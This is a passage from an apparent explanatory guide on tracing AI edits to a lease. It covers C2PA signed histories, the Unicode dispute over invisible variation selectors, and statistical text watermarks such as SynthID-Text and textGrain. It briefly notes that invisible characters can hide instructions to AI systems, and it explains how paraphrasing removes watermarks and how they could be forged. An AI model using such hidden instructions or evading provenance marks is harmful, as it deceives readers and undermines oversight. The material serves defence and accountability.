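Step 6 is necessary to catch unrecorded changes to words like "thirty". If the log omitted both changes to the number but recorded the rest of the AI's rewording, step 5 would still produce the signed sentence, with "sixty" in it, and would not detect the omission.

If all 100 leases in a random sample pass, the firm can state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 percent of its leases have gaps. If the true share of leases with gaps is p, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of documents checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

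| Leases checked | Upper limit if none has a gap | Upper limit if one has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If a firm has 10,000 leases and a sample of 100 shows no gaps in the edit records, almost 300 leases could still have gaps. The sample can't support the claim that the firm logs every edit, though a single confirmed gap would disprove it.

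The calculation also assumes that the check finds every gap in the sample. If it found only half, about the share of alterations that the best AI reader caught in Dai's test, the limit for a clean sample of 100 would double to about 6 percent. Software should therefore do the comparisons in steps 5 and 6, and people should investigate whatever it finds.

Random sampling is a poor way to catch a single altered document. If one lease among 10,000 has been falsified, a random sample of 100 has a 1 percent chance of including it. Any disputed lease therefore needs the full check, even if the firm's last audit found no problems.

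## Attaching a signed history to a document with C2PA

The lease's record so far is stored outside the lease file, so a tenant who receives the file by email gets none of the record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for putting a signed history inside a file or linking one to it. Its everyday name for these histories is Content Credentials.

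Much of the standard deals with photos, audio and video, but it also covers Word documents, PDFs, web pages and plain text. It has fields for nearly every fact that a record of an AI edit should contain, but most of the useful ones are optional, so a valid history can leave out what the AI changed.

### How an editor builds the history

C2PA's signed data structure is called a manifest. Suppose the drafter's AI editor writes one when it saves the sentence with "thirty". The steps below follow versions 2.2 and 2.3 (2026) of C2PA's standard, *Content Credentials*.

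1. The editor writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them lists actions, such as "opened" and "edited". Each action can have a time, the name and version of the software, and a code that distinguishes human edits from AI output.
2. It describes the earlier version of the lease as an ingredient, marks it as the parent of the new version, and copies in any manifest that the earlier version had. The instruction "Tidy this sentence" can be an ingredient too, marked as an input.
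3. It computes a hash of the document, leaving out the part of the file that holds the manifest, and stores the hash in another assertion. This ties the history to the exact text.
4. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim.
5. It signs the claim, and it can add a trusted timestamp.

If the drafter's word processor does the same, the final lease contains three manifests:

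| | Drafter's first version | AI's version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | created | opened, edited | opened, edited |
| Ingredients | none | the first version; "Tidy this sentence" | the AI's version |
| Text behind the hash | "sixty days notice" | "thirty days' written notice" | "sixty days' written notice" |

These manifests don't normally contain the old text. The middle one has a hash of the sentence with "thirty", but the file contains only the version with "sixty". A reader would learn that an AI edited the lease at 10:14 and that someone edited it again a minute later, but not that the notice period had changed. Guessing numbers until the hash matched would be hopeless for a forty-page lease with other unknown changes.

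The editor can avoid the problem by embedding the earlier text in the ingredient. The text then stays in later manifests unless someone redacts it, which the software must declare. A history fails the check if someone redacts the list of actions or the document's hash. A landlord could therefore remove the embedded "thirty", but could not remove the AI's edit from the list without the history failing the check. However, a user can also tell the software not to copy the earlier manifests, which loses much more than redaction does.

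C2PA is better at identifying software than people. Earlier versions had an "actors" field for naming the people or tools involved in an action, but C2PA removed it in version 2.0. The signing certificate usually belongs to the software's maker, so it wouldn't identify the drafter. In a presentation to a group at the web standards body W3C, C2PA (2024) listed identity among the extensions that other groups were developing.

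A signer can also include assertions without vouching for them. The claim lists assertions the signer created separately from those the software gathered, and C2PA attributes only the created ones to the signer. Anyone relying on a history in a dispute should check which list contains the AI's edit.

### Pointing to a single word

An action can point to a particular span of text, and not only to the file. Since version 2.1, an action's optional "changes" field has accepted a list of regions, and a region can be a range of characters. A simplified entry for the AI's change to the notice period might look like this:

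```json
{
  "action": "c2pa.edited",
  "when": "2026-12-01T10:14:07Z",
  "softwareAgent": {"name": "Example AI editor", "version": "4.1"},
  "changes": [{
    "region": [{
      "type": "textual",
      "text": {"selectors": [{"selector": {
        "fragment": "xpointer(/w:document/w:body/w:p[12])",
        "start": 53,
        "end": 58
      }}]}
    }],
    "description": "Replaced 'sixty' with 'thirty'"
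  }]
}
```

The "fragment" is the address of the twelfth paragraph in a Word file. The two numbers are the positions of the first and last letters of "thirty", counting from 1. The description is free text, so the editor can also keep the old wording there.

An editor can leave all of this out. If "changes" is missing, the extent of the edit is undefined. C2PA's own example for Word has the description "AI assistant edited content" and a path with no paragraph number, which would normally match every paragraph in the document's body. An editor that copied the example would produce a valid history that wouldn't help a reader find "thirty".

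How precisely a region can be specified also depends on the file format. In a PDF with structure tags, a region can identify a section, a paragraph and a range of characters. In C2PA's example for a PDF without tags, the software can only specify a page and a rectangle. C2PA addresses regions using rules for XML and PDF files, and it isn't clear how an editor should address a region in plain text.

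Positions also go out of date. If someone later inserts a paragraph above the notice clause, the twelfth paragraph becomes the thirteenth, but the AI's manifest still describes the version the AI saved. A reader needs that version to interpret the positions, which is another reason to embed it.

If editing software sets the field "allActionsIncluded" to true, the value is meant to indicate that nothing happened to the file beyond the listed actions. If the field is false or missing, readers may assume that there were other edits. The field is useful, but its value comes from the software itself, so the audit in the previous section would have to test whether it is accurate.

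### What a reader's software checks

Software that checks a C2PA history is called a validator. It finds the manifests and takes the last one as the current one, then does the following:

1. It checks the signature, whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list, and any timestamp.
2. It looks for a sign that the issuer has revoked the certificate.
3. It recalculates the hash of each assertion and compares it with the claim.
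4. It checks the ingredients and their manifests.
5. It hashes the document and compares the result with the stored hash.

If the document's hash doesn't match, the validator can't tell whether someone changed the lease or whether it has found the wrong manifest. C2PA advises against displaying an invalid history. Software that displays one anyway must warn the reader and must not attribute the contents to the signer.

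If every check succeeds, the reader knows whose key signed the history and that the hashed parts of the file haven't changed since. An editor may leave some metadata out of the hash, such as an unverified user name, and the validator reports these extra exclusions. The checks don't establish whether the history is true, because a false label can be hashed and signed just like a correct one. Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", only whether it belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering.

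### A camera with valid signatures on false histories

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

The cryptography had worked, but the camera had signed a false statement. A document editor could fail in the same way, for example by labelling every edit made through a certain menu as human. If it did this for six months, thousands of leases might have validly signed but incorrect histories. Revoking the editor's certificate would warn readers about every lease signed with it, but wouldn't show which histories were wrong.

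Some readers wouldn't get the warning. A validator may skip the online revocation check or get no response, and C2PA classes both outcomes as information, not failures. A file signed before the revocation can also keep passing if it has a trusted timestamp. That is sensible for the correctly labelled leases, which would otherwise lose their histories through no fault of the drafter, but it also lets the mislabelled ones keep passing.

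*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) describes C2PA as a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. This advice seems right for a lease if the C2PA history is the only record. Relying on C2PA is less of a concern if the firm also keeps the versions and the log separately and can compare them with the signed history.

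### Three ways to attach a history to text

An editor can add the manifest to a .docx file's zip archive as one more file. In a PDF, the editor can append each update to the end of the file with its own set of manifests, without invalidating the earlier ones. This would suit a contract that several people amend in turn.

Text files have no obvious place for a manifest. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods that version 2.4 of the standard offers. Encypher sells C2PA services and helped write the text part of the standard.

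| Method | Where the manifest goes | Added by a 10,000-byte manifest | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's head section, as embedded data or a link | About 13 kB, or one short link | Web pages |
| Structured text | In a comment or the settings block at the top of the file, as embedded data or a link | About 13 kB, or one short link | Source code, configuration files, Markdown |
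| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end | About 39 kB | Text that people copy and paste |

The 13 kB comes from base64, a common encoding that turns every three bytes into four ordinary characters.

The structured-text method puts the manifest between two marker lines that the host program ignores. Another library, *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, lists comment styles for programming languages, Markdown and even subtitle files. In a Markdown copy of the lease, the comment could look like this:

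```
<!-- -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://example.com/lease.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST----- -->
```

Linking to the manifest keeps the file small, but the manifest must still be at the linked address when someone needs it. A dispute over a lease may begin years after signing, by which time the firm may have changed its website or software supplier. Embedding the manifest is safer for a document like a lease.

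### The cost of invisible characters

The plain-text method uses variation selectors, which are invisible Unicode characters. A variation selector normally follows a visible character and selects a version of it, such as the colour or black-and-white form of an emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so C2PA encodes each byte of the manifest as one selector.

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, 16 of the selectors take up three bytes and the other 240 take up four. If every byte value is equally common, the average is:

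**(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) ÷ 256 = 3.94 bytes**

A 10,000-byte manifest therefore adds 10,000 invisible characters and about 39 kB, plus a short header. The final lease sentence has 79 visible characters, so the file becomes about 500 times larger. C2PA doesn't allow compressed manifests with the type of hash this method uses. Three manifests of this size, one for each version of the sentence, would add 30,000 invisible characters and bring the file to about 118 kB.

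The number of characters matters more than the file size, because storage is cheap. Some programs count 240 of the 256 selectors as two characters each, which makes the hidden part of the one-manifest file about 19,400 characters long. A web form with a 10,000-character limit would reject this short sentence, and the user would not know why.

According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, the C2PA standard recommends it only where no other method is feasible.

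### What happens to the lease sentence

To check plain text, a validator removes the hidden characters, converts the remaining text to a standard form and hashes it. Because of the conversion, the hash is the same whether a program stores "é" as one character or as an "e" plus an accent, but most other differences change the hash.

| What someone does with the signed sentence | What the validator finds | Result |
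|---|---|---|
| Copies all of it, including the hidden characters | A manifest with a matching hash | Passes |
| Changes "sixty" to "thirty" and leaves the hidden characters | A manifest with a different hash | Fails, without showing which word changed |
| Copies it without the hidden characters | No manifest | Nothing to check |
| Quotes only "The tenant may end the lease" | No manifest | Nothing to check |
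| Quotes "sixty days' written notice." with the hidden characters after it | A manifest with a different hash | Fails, although the quotation is accurate |
| Pastes it into a document with another signed clause | Two manifests | Fails |

Someone who wants to deceive the tenant can remove the hidden characters before changing the number. The altered sentence then looks like any other unsigned text. But an honest person can cause a failure by accident. Many programs replace the straight apostrophe in "days'" with a curly one, and the standard form treats these as different characters, so the hash changes.

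A failed check is therefore a reason to find the original, not evidence of dishonesty. A missing history means even less, because most text has never had one.

### When a platform or program removes the history

Photos often lose their C2PA data when people share them, because social media platforms commonly shrink or re-encode uploaded pictures and discard the attached metadata. Documents can lose theirs when someone pastes the text into an email, prints and scans the pages, or saves the file in a program that doesn't support C2PA.

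C2PA lets software recover a manifest that has been stripped from a file by finding a copy in an online repository. To make the copy findable, the publisher can put an invisible watermark in the content that links to the manifest, or compute a fingerprint of the content that also matches near-copies.

A recovered history usually fails the hash check, as C2PA tells implementers to expect, because the stripped copy is no longer identical to the signed file. This may not matter for a photo that a platform has only shrunk, since a person can compare the two pictures and see that they show the same scene. But a lease with "thirty" in place of "sixty" would also look much the same as the original. Someone would have to compare the texts word by word, which would require the signed document and not just its manifest. A fingerprint of one standard clause might also match leases from many other firms.

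In practice, a firm can give both parties the complete signed file when they sign the lease, and keep another copy that nobody edits.

### The dispute with Unicode

C2PA's use of invisible characters also brought it into conflict with the people who maintain Unicode. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (January 2026), Constable and Hadley informed Unicode's technical committee about the method and argued that it used valid characters in a way that did not conform to the Unicode standard. A variation selector is supposed to modify the character before it, and the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* accepts only combinations on its official lists. C2PA's method instead uses a long run of selectors to represent the bytes of a manifest.

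Constable and Hadley quote C2PA as saying it chose these characters because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" while still being valid Unicode. The history can therefore be copied along with the text. Constable and Hadley suspected that approaching EU rules on marking AI output had added urgency.

They accepted that the design was unlikely to interfere with searching or with the way letters join on screen, which had been a common objection to earlier proposals for hidden labels. They also acknowledged that the relevant chapter of the Unicode standard did not explicitly mention conformance. But they argued more broadly that text with embedded metadata is no longer plain text, and that this information belongs in a structured format such as HTML or PDF.

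The committee discussed the paper later that month. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record concerns about fragility, security and conformance, and an acknowledgement that the standard's own wording was deficient. The committee recommended that Unicode's officers set up a formal liaison with C2PA, but the minutes record no agreement between the two organisations.

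In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (March 2026) proposed formally defining a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a suitable visible character and one selector. Any other selector would be "misplaced", and software should display it with the symbol for a missing character, often an empty box.

Under that proposal, every selector in a C2PA manifest would be misplaced. The first selector follows a different invisible character, which C2PA puts at the start of the hidden text and which can't be the base of a variation sequence. Every later selector follows another selector. Software that followed the proposal would show about 10,000 boxes after the lease sentence.

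The committee adopted a revised version in April for Unicode 18.0. The March draft had defined many kinds of misplaced invisible characters, including tag characters and fillers used in Korean text. The decision in the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) lists only the definitions for variation sequences and their parts, and updated guidance on the security risks of invisible characters. Davis wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible. Scherer replied that the working group had not reached consensus on stronger and broader drafts because of difficult special cases.

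The adopted definitions support Constable and Hadley's view that C2PA's hidden text is not a legitimate use of variation selectors. But the definitions probably won't make every program show the hidden text as 10,000 boxes, because the committee left the wording on misplaced selectors to an editor, and software makers decide how closely to follow such advice.

Version 2.4 of C2PA keeps the invisible-character method but adds the HTML and comment methods as alternatives. It advises using invisible characters only as a last resort, which partly addresses Unicode's objection, although the practical problems would justify the same advice. Security is another reason to avoid them. Freytag and colleagues warn that attackers can use misplaced invisible characters to hide instructions to AI systems, so security software has a good reason to remove them, and doing so would also remove a signed history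 stored in them.

### Which document editors write C2PA data

C2PA announced in February 2026 that manifests were available for plain text documents. The standard therefore supports such files, but people's editors may not write manifests in them. C2PA (2025) explains that its specifications set requirements for file formats and for the tools that write and check histories, but do not define how products implement them.

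Microsoft's document editors are the most promising of the mainstream ones, because the company's documentation from 30 November describes C2PA credentials for AI text. Those credentials would reveal "thirty" only if they contained an earlier version of the document or a description of the change, and a firm should test for these before relying on the product.

The tools for plain text are mainly for programmers. Encypher's free library, available in four programming languages, inserts a finished manifest into a text, but users need other software or Encypher's paid service to create and sign the manifest.

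You can test a Word-compatible editor with the lease sentence:

1. Ask the AI to change "sixty" to "thirty", save the file and make a copy.
2. Change the ending of the copy's name from .docx to .zip and open it. Look for a file ending in .c2pa, normally in a folder called META-INF. If there isn't one, the history may be online, or the editor may not have written one.
3. Open the original in a C2PA validator. Check whether the "edited" action names the AI, whether it has a "changes" field, and whether the word "sixty" survives anywhere in the history.
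4. Change "thirty" back to "sixty" by hand, save the file and check it again. The history should now have a second edit and still contain the first.
5. Email the file to a colleague who uses a different editor, ask them to save it and return it, and see what remains.

A firm whose editor fails this test can still sign a history with general C2PA tools. It could put the three versions, the instruction and the comparisons in one PDF and sign that. Validators will report the signer as untrusted unless the firm's certificate comes from an issuer on a list they use. The firm should therefore agree with the other side beforehand on which certificates to accept.

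## Watermarking the text an AI inserts

A C2PA history can disappear when someone copies a clause into an email. A watermark stays in the copied text because it is a pattern in the AI's word choices. But a detector needs many words to find the pattern, and most edits contain only a few.

### How a green list works

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For every token it generates, the system goes through four steps:

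1. The model gives each possible next token a score, as it would without a watermark.
2. The software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens, often half.
4. The software adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the score of every green token. The model then picks a token at random, with higher scores more likely to win.

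The lists change with the previous token, so "written" might be green after "days'" and red after "prior".

If the model is equally likely to continue "thirty days'" with "written" or "prior", and only "written" is green, a δ of 2 raises the chance of "written" from 50 to 88 percent. But if "notice" has a 99 percent chance of being the next word and is red, its chance falls only to 93 percent, even if every alternative is green. The watermark therefore has the most effect where several words are likely to come next.

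A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. Someone who writes without knowing the key should pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

**z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))**

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted a z above 4 as a detection, which should happen by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 human texts. With half the vocabulary green and a δ of 2, their small test model averaged about 160 green tokens per 200-token passage. The detector flagged 98.4 percent of these passages and none of about 500 human ones.

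Repetition can cause false alarms. A lease may contain "the landlord" fifty times, and if "landlord" is green after "the", counting every repeat would make a lease written entirely by people look watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once. Even then, as *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) points out, the promised false-alarm rate depends on the assumption that the green lists after different tokens are independent.

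### Why a short edit escapes

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 70 percent of an AI's tokens are green, a somewhat weaker signal than in the 2023 experiments. Human text is 50 percent green.

| Text tested | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI passage | 200 | 100 | 140 | 40 ÷ 7.07 = 5.7 |
| A short AI insertion, tested alone | 20 | 10 | 14 | 4 ÷ 2.24 = 1.8 |
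| The same insertion in an otherwise human document | 500 | 250 | 254 | 4 ÷ 11.18 = 0.4 |

The watermark is easy to detect in the long passage. It is harder to detect in the 20-token insertion, even though the proportion of green tokens is the same, because a person would produce at least 14 green tokens out of 20 by chance about 6 percent of the time.

In the last row, 240 of the 480 human tokens are green, the number expected by chance. The insertion adds four more green tokens than expected, but the count for a human document of this length typically varies by about 11 in either direction. More than a third of wholly human documents would score at least as high.

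Under these assumptions, a document of T tokens with n AI tokens has an expected z of 0.4n ÷ √T. An AI passage tested alone needs 100 tokens to reach a z of 4. A 500-token document needs about 224 AI tokens, and a 10,000-token document needs 1,000. If an AI added about 300 words of new terms to a long lease, a test of the whole document would probably miss them.

The watermark can't reliably show whether the AI or the drafter edited the lease sentence. The only new word is "written", which has a 70 percent chance of being green if the AI chose it and a 50 percent chance if the drafter did. A stronger watermark wouldn't help much, because a single token can't score above 1 when half the vocabulary is green.

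### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, uses a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each one numbers called g-values, computed from the key and the preceding tokens (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

For the word after "thirty days'", the candidates might be "written", "notice", "written" and "prior". The software pairs them up and keeps the candidate with the higher g-value in each pair. It then compares the two remaining candidates using new g-values. "Written" appears twice because the model gave it a higher probability, so it is more likely to be chosen, as it would be without a watermark.

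In its "non-distortionary" mode, the system selects each word exactly as often, averaged over all possible keys, as the model would have without the watermark. Its "distortionary" mode gives up some quality for a stronger signal, according to Nature Asia.

The detector recalculates the g-values and averages them. *Claude now watermarks its text* explains the basic test, in which each g-value in human text is like a coin toss that gives 0 or 1:

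**z = (average g − 0.5) / √(1 ÷ 4mn)**

Here m is the number of rounds and n is the number of tokens. With 30 rounds and an average of 0.52, a 200-token passage scores about 3.1 and a 20-token insertion about 1.0, so short edits are a problem for this method too.

Google tested whether watermarking affected the quality of its Gemini chatbot's responses. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the team compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that users didn't mind the watermark in chat, but the ratings don't measure whether a detector would find it in an edited document.

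Nemecek and colleagues tested how well the public version of SynthID-Text detects watermarked text from two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector to flag 1 percent of unwatermarked text. It detected 39 percent of 200-token watermarked prose passages from either model, and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token passages. It did barely better than chance on code.

Their results support Google's claim about quality. An AI judge showed almost no preference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, and the watermark altered the prose no more than rerunning the model did. On one of the two models, however, the share of programs that worked fell by about three percentage points.

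The team used a simple average of the g-values, but SynthID-Text also comes with a trained detector that may do better. Longer-range patterns could also help. *TTMark* (2026) watermarks pairs of tokens instead of single ones, which raised SynthID-Text's detection rate from 50.3 to 73.2 percent in one test at a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent.

### What the main AI companies use

Gemini has used SynthID-Text since 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would use a version of the same method. The company has since added it to older models, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not mark their output reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

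OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company announced it on 5 October for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU and planned to roll it out over several weeks. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A clause that someone drafted with ChatGPT in Chicago may therefore have no watermark.

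Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, explained the idea to Fan (2026) for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Averaged across all the keys, the two words remain equally likely, but someone with the right key can check the text for that key's bias.

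The software also limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark can use up, which OpenAI calls an entropy budget. With some earlier methods, the key and the preceding words could completely determine the next word, so a user who asked the same question twice would get answers that were too similar. However, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that the extra randomness weakens the evidence available to a detector.

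Even so, OpenAI's published results are better than those for the public version of SynthID-Text:

| Watermark and tester | Text | Found at 200 tokens | Found at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | Answers to open-ended questions | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain, tested by OpenAI | Psychology | About 80% | About 95% |

Both tests aimed for a 1 percent false-positive rate, but they used different models and texts, which may explain much of the gap. *TextSeal2* (2026), from the team behind Meta's TextSeal watermark, gives some support to OpenAI. It finds that textGrain detects the most text of several methods when their answers are equally varied, although it slows the model down.

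OpenAI also reports "substantially lower" detection for mathematics. The detection rate for a lease is probably closer to the rate for mathematics than to the rate for psychology, because so much of a lease's wording is fixed.

### Searching for a marked passage

Testing each part of a document separately avoids the dilution that hid the 20-token insertion. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) describes an early version of this approach from Kirchenbauer's group. The method slides windows of every possible size across the text and finds the highest z-score. A 500-token document has 125,250 such windows.

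Each additional window tested raises the chance that some human text will look watermarked by luck. Suppose an investigator divides a wholly human 500-token document into just 25 blocks of 20 tokens and flags any block with at least 14 green tokens. Each block has about a 6 percent chance of being falsely flagged, which gives the document about a 77 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1 percent, each block can have a rate of only 0.04 percent, so the investigator must require at least 18 green tokens out of 20. Even if an AI insertion lined up with a block and each of its tokens had a 70 percent chance of being green, the test would detect it less than 4 percent of the time.

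Searching works much better for long insertions. Meta's *TextSeal* (2026) hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia articles of up to 12,000 tokens. In the green-list example above, a 400-token passage would score 8 alone and about 1.5 in a test of a whole 12,000-token document. TextSeal's detector combines tests of the whole text and of smaller regions, and it far outperformed whole-document tests when the watermarked text was reasonably concentrated.

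The team then split the 400 tokens into equal fragments and spread them through 8,000 tokens of other text. The detector still found the watermark with three fragments of about 133 tokens each. The researchers also tried five fragments of 80 tokens, but report success only with up to three fragments. They had chosen settings that strengthen the signal. Even 80 tokens is far longer than a typical correction to a lease.

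BELL, a newer method described in *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization* (2026), tries to save work by testing only a few places in a document. It scans the document, concentrates its tests on promising regions and combines the results for each region into an e-value. Without a watermark, an e-value averages at most 1, so chance alone produces a value of 20 or more at most one time in 20. A final step corrects for having tested many regions, giving larger regions more weight.

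*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a detector can identify the individual tokens that still carry the watermark signal after a person has edited the text. A better search method can't recover evidence that is missing from a short or heavily edited passage.

Other methods estimate what share of a document carries the watermark, without locating the watermarked text. In the green-list example, the 500-token document is 50.8 percent green. Human text averages 50 percent green and AI text 70 percent, so the best estimate of the AI share is 0.8 ÷ 20, or 4 percent. That estimate is correct, but its 95 percent margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and would still be about 5 points with 10,000 tokens.

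The estimate also covers only the words that still carry the signal. Li told Fan that a watermark can't directly show how much of a passage is AI-generated. Someone who rewrites an AI's draft can remove most of its watermark while keeping its ideas, and an AI that translates a person's essay watermarks the whole translation.

### What editing does to the signal

Legal and factual text leaves a model little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of "Newton's *Principia*", after which the next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice for the watermark to influence. A lease has many places where the wording is fixed like this, including names, dates, rents and phrases that lawyers copy from standard forms. A number that the AI gets wrong, such as "thirty", is about one token long and no more likely to be detectable than a harmless synonym.

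An AI can also change a document without adding anything. If it deletes the word "not" from a clause, the detector has no new token to examine. In a green-list system, the next word now follows a different one, so it may move between the green and red lists, but only by chance. A watermark therefore can't reveal deletions, which can be the most important edits in a contract.

Human revision then weakens any signal there was. In the lease, changing "thirty" back to "sixty" removes one AI token and also changes the green list for "days'". *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes versions that calculate each list from several preceding tokens, so changing one word can affect the lists for several later ones.

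A watermark in a long passage can survive a fair amount of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if someone changed 200 tokens in a fully green passage of 1,000, in the most damaging way possible, the z-score would still be about 6.3. But no practical watermark produces fully green text. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent. An editor who thoroughly reworks an AI's paragraph could easily change that much.

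Human wording that an AI repeats is harder to classify. A model may regenerate a whole sentence to correct part of it, as the lease AI did, so the watermarking software acts on every token. But when the model is copying, the next word is nearly certain, so the software has little effect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw this when their model reproduced a human sports article almost word for word. The output scored −1.13, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than chance would predict.

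Anthropic expects that proofreading will often leave too few marked words to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could give those drafts an AI signature. Both can be right, since correcting commas should leave almost no trace, while a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A request to "improve the flow" could fall anywhere between the two.

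Nobody outside the companies knows how often detectors flag human text that an AI has lightly edited. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed text, and say measuring them for Claude would require access to Claude's detector. The EU's code of practice avoids part of the problem by excluding text under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University.

One option is to leave the watermark off when a user asks only for corrections. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) proposes software that recognises the type of request and applies a suitable rule. When proofreading, it could leave a person's own medical disclaimer unmarked, but it could watermark medical advice that the AI writes. This would protect writers from misleading detection results. However, if a proofreading AI added "written" to a lease, the change would carry no watermark, although a watermark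 on one word would be undetectable in practice.

### Missing marks and misleading ones

Rewriting can remove a watermark without much loss of quality. Nemecek and colleagues review studies in which paraphrasing with another AI substantially weakened the watermark and translation destroyed it. They also cite a theoretical result that someone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. That doesn't make removal easy for everyone, but failing to detect a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The AI may also not have watermarked its output, or the investigator may lack the key needed to detect the watermark.

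A positive result is better evidence, because human text seldom matches a key by chance over hundreds of words. How much better depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a firm tests 10,000 leases, and 100 contain a long AI passage. A detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 95 leases correctly and 99 wrongly. A positive result would then justify checking the records and asking questions, but not accusing anyone.

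Even a correctly detected watermark can mislead readers about what the AI wrote. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* notes that a watermark strong enough to survive harmless edits also survives edits that change the meaning. Suppose an AI writes a page of lease termination terms with a notice period of sixty days, and the landlord later changes "sixty" to "thirty". The detector will still find the watermark, and the landlord can blame the AI for the shorter period. The tenant would need the AI's original version to show that it wrote "sixty".

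Someone could also have an AI rephrase another person's work and then present the watermark as proof that the person used AI. An attacker could instead learn enough about the pattern to imitate it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend monitoring access to a detector because many queries could reveal the watermark's lists.

For these reasons, a watermark supports a statement such as "this AI system probably processed some version of this passage". It can't show who gave the instruction or what happened to the text afterwards, as *Watermarks are statistical signals not authenticity layers* also argues. Anthropic similarly concedes that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

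### Who holds the key

Anyone with the key can check for the watermark, but the key also makes the watermark easier to remove or forge. Companies therefore usually keep the key secret and let approved users submit text to a detector.

Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Private individuals and their lawyers aren't on the list. OpenAI gives access to its detector to researchers and expert organisations whose applications it approves. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark.

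A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A passage that barely crosses the threshold gets the same "yes" as one whose score human writing would reach only once in a billion attempts. Google's published detector adds "uncertain" as a third answer, which helps, but a court or an auditor would also want the score, the threshold and the false-positive rate.

The company also sets the detection threshold and controls the tool that could prove the company wrong. Nemecek and colleagues recommend published error rates, independent audits and a way to dispute results that doesn't rely on the company alone. With some watermark designs, anyone can use a public key to check the mark but not to forge it, so companies that keep detection secret do so partly by choice.

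Audits would also help with privacy, because outsiders can't tell from the text whether a company gives each customer a different watermarking key. A company that did so could identify the source of a text by seeing which key matched. Anthropic states that its watermark can't identify a user or organisation, and the published SynthID-Text method stores no such information.

Each company has its own keys, and no shared detector covers them all. Someone who doesn't know which AI edited a lease would have to ask several companies to check it. If five detectors each have an independent 1 percent false-positive rate, a document written entirely by humans has nearly a 5 percent chance of at least one match.

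### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. According to internal documents quoted by Willison (2024), a survey the company commissioned found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users, 69 percent believed such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

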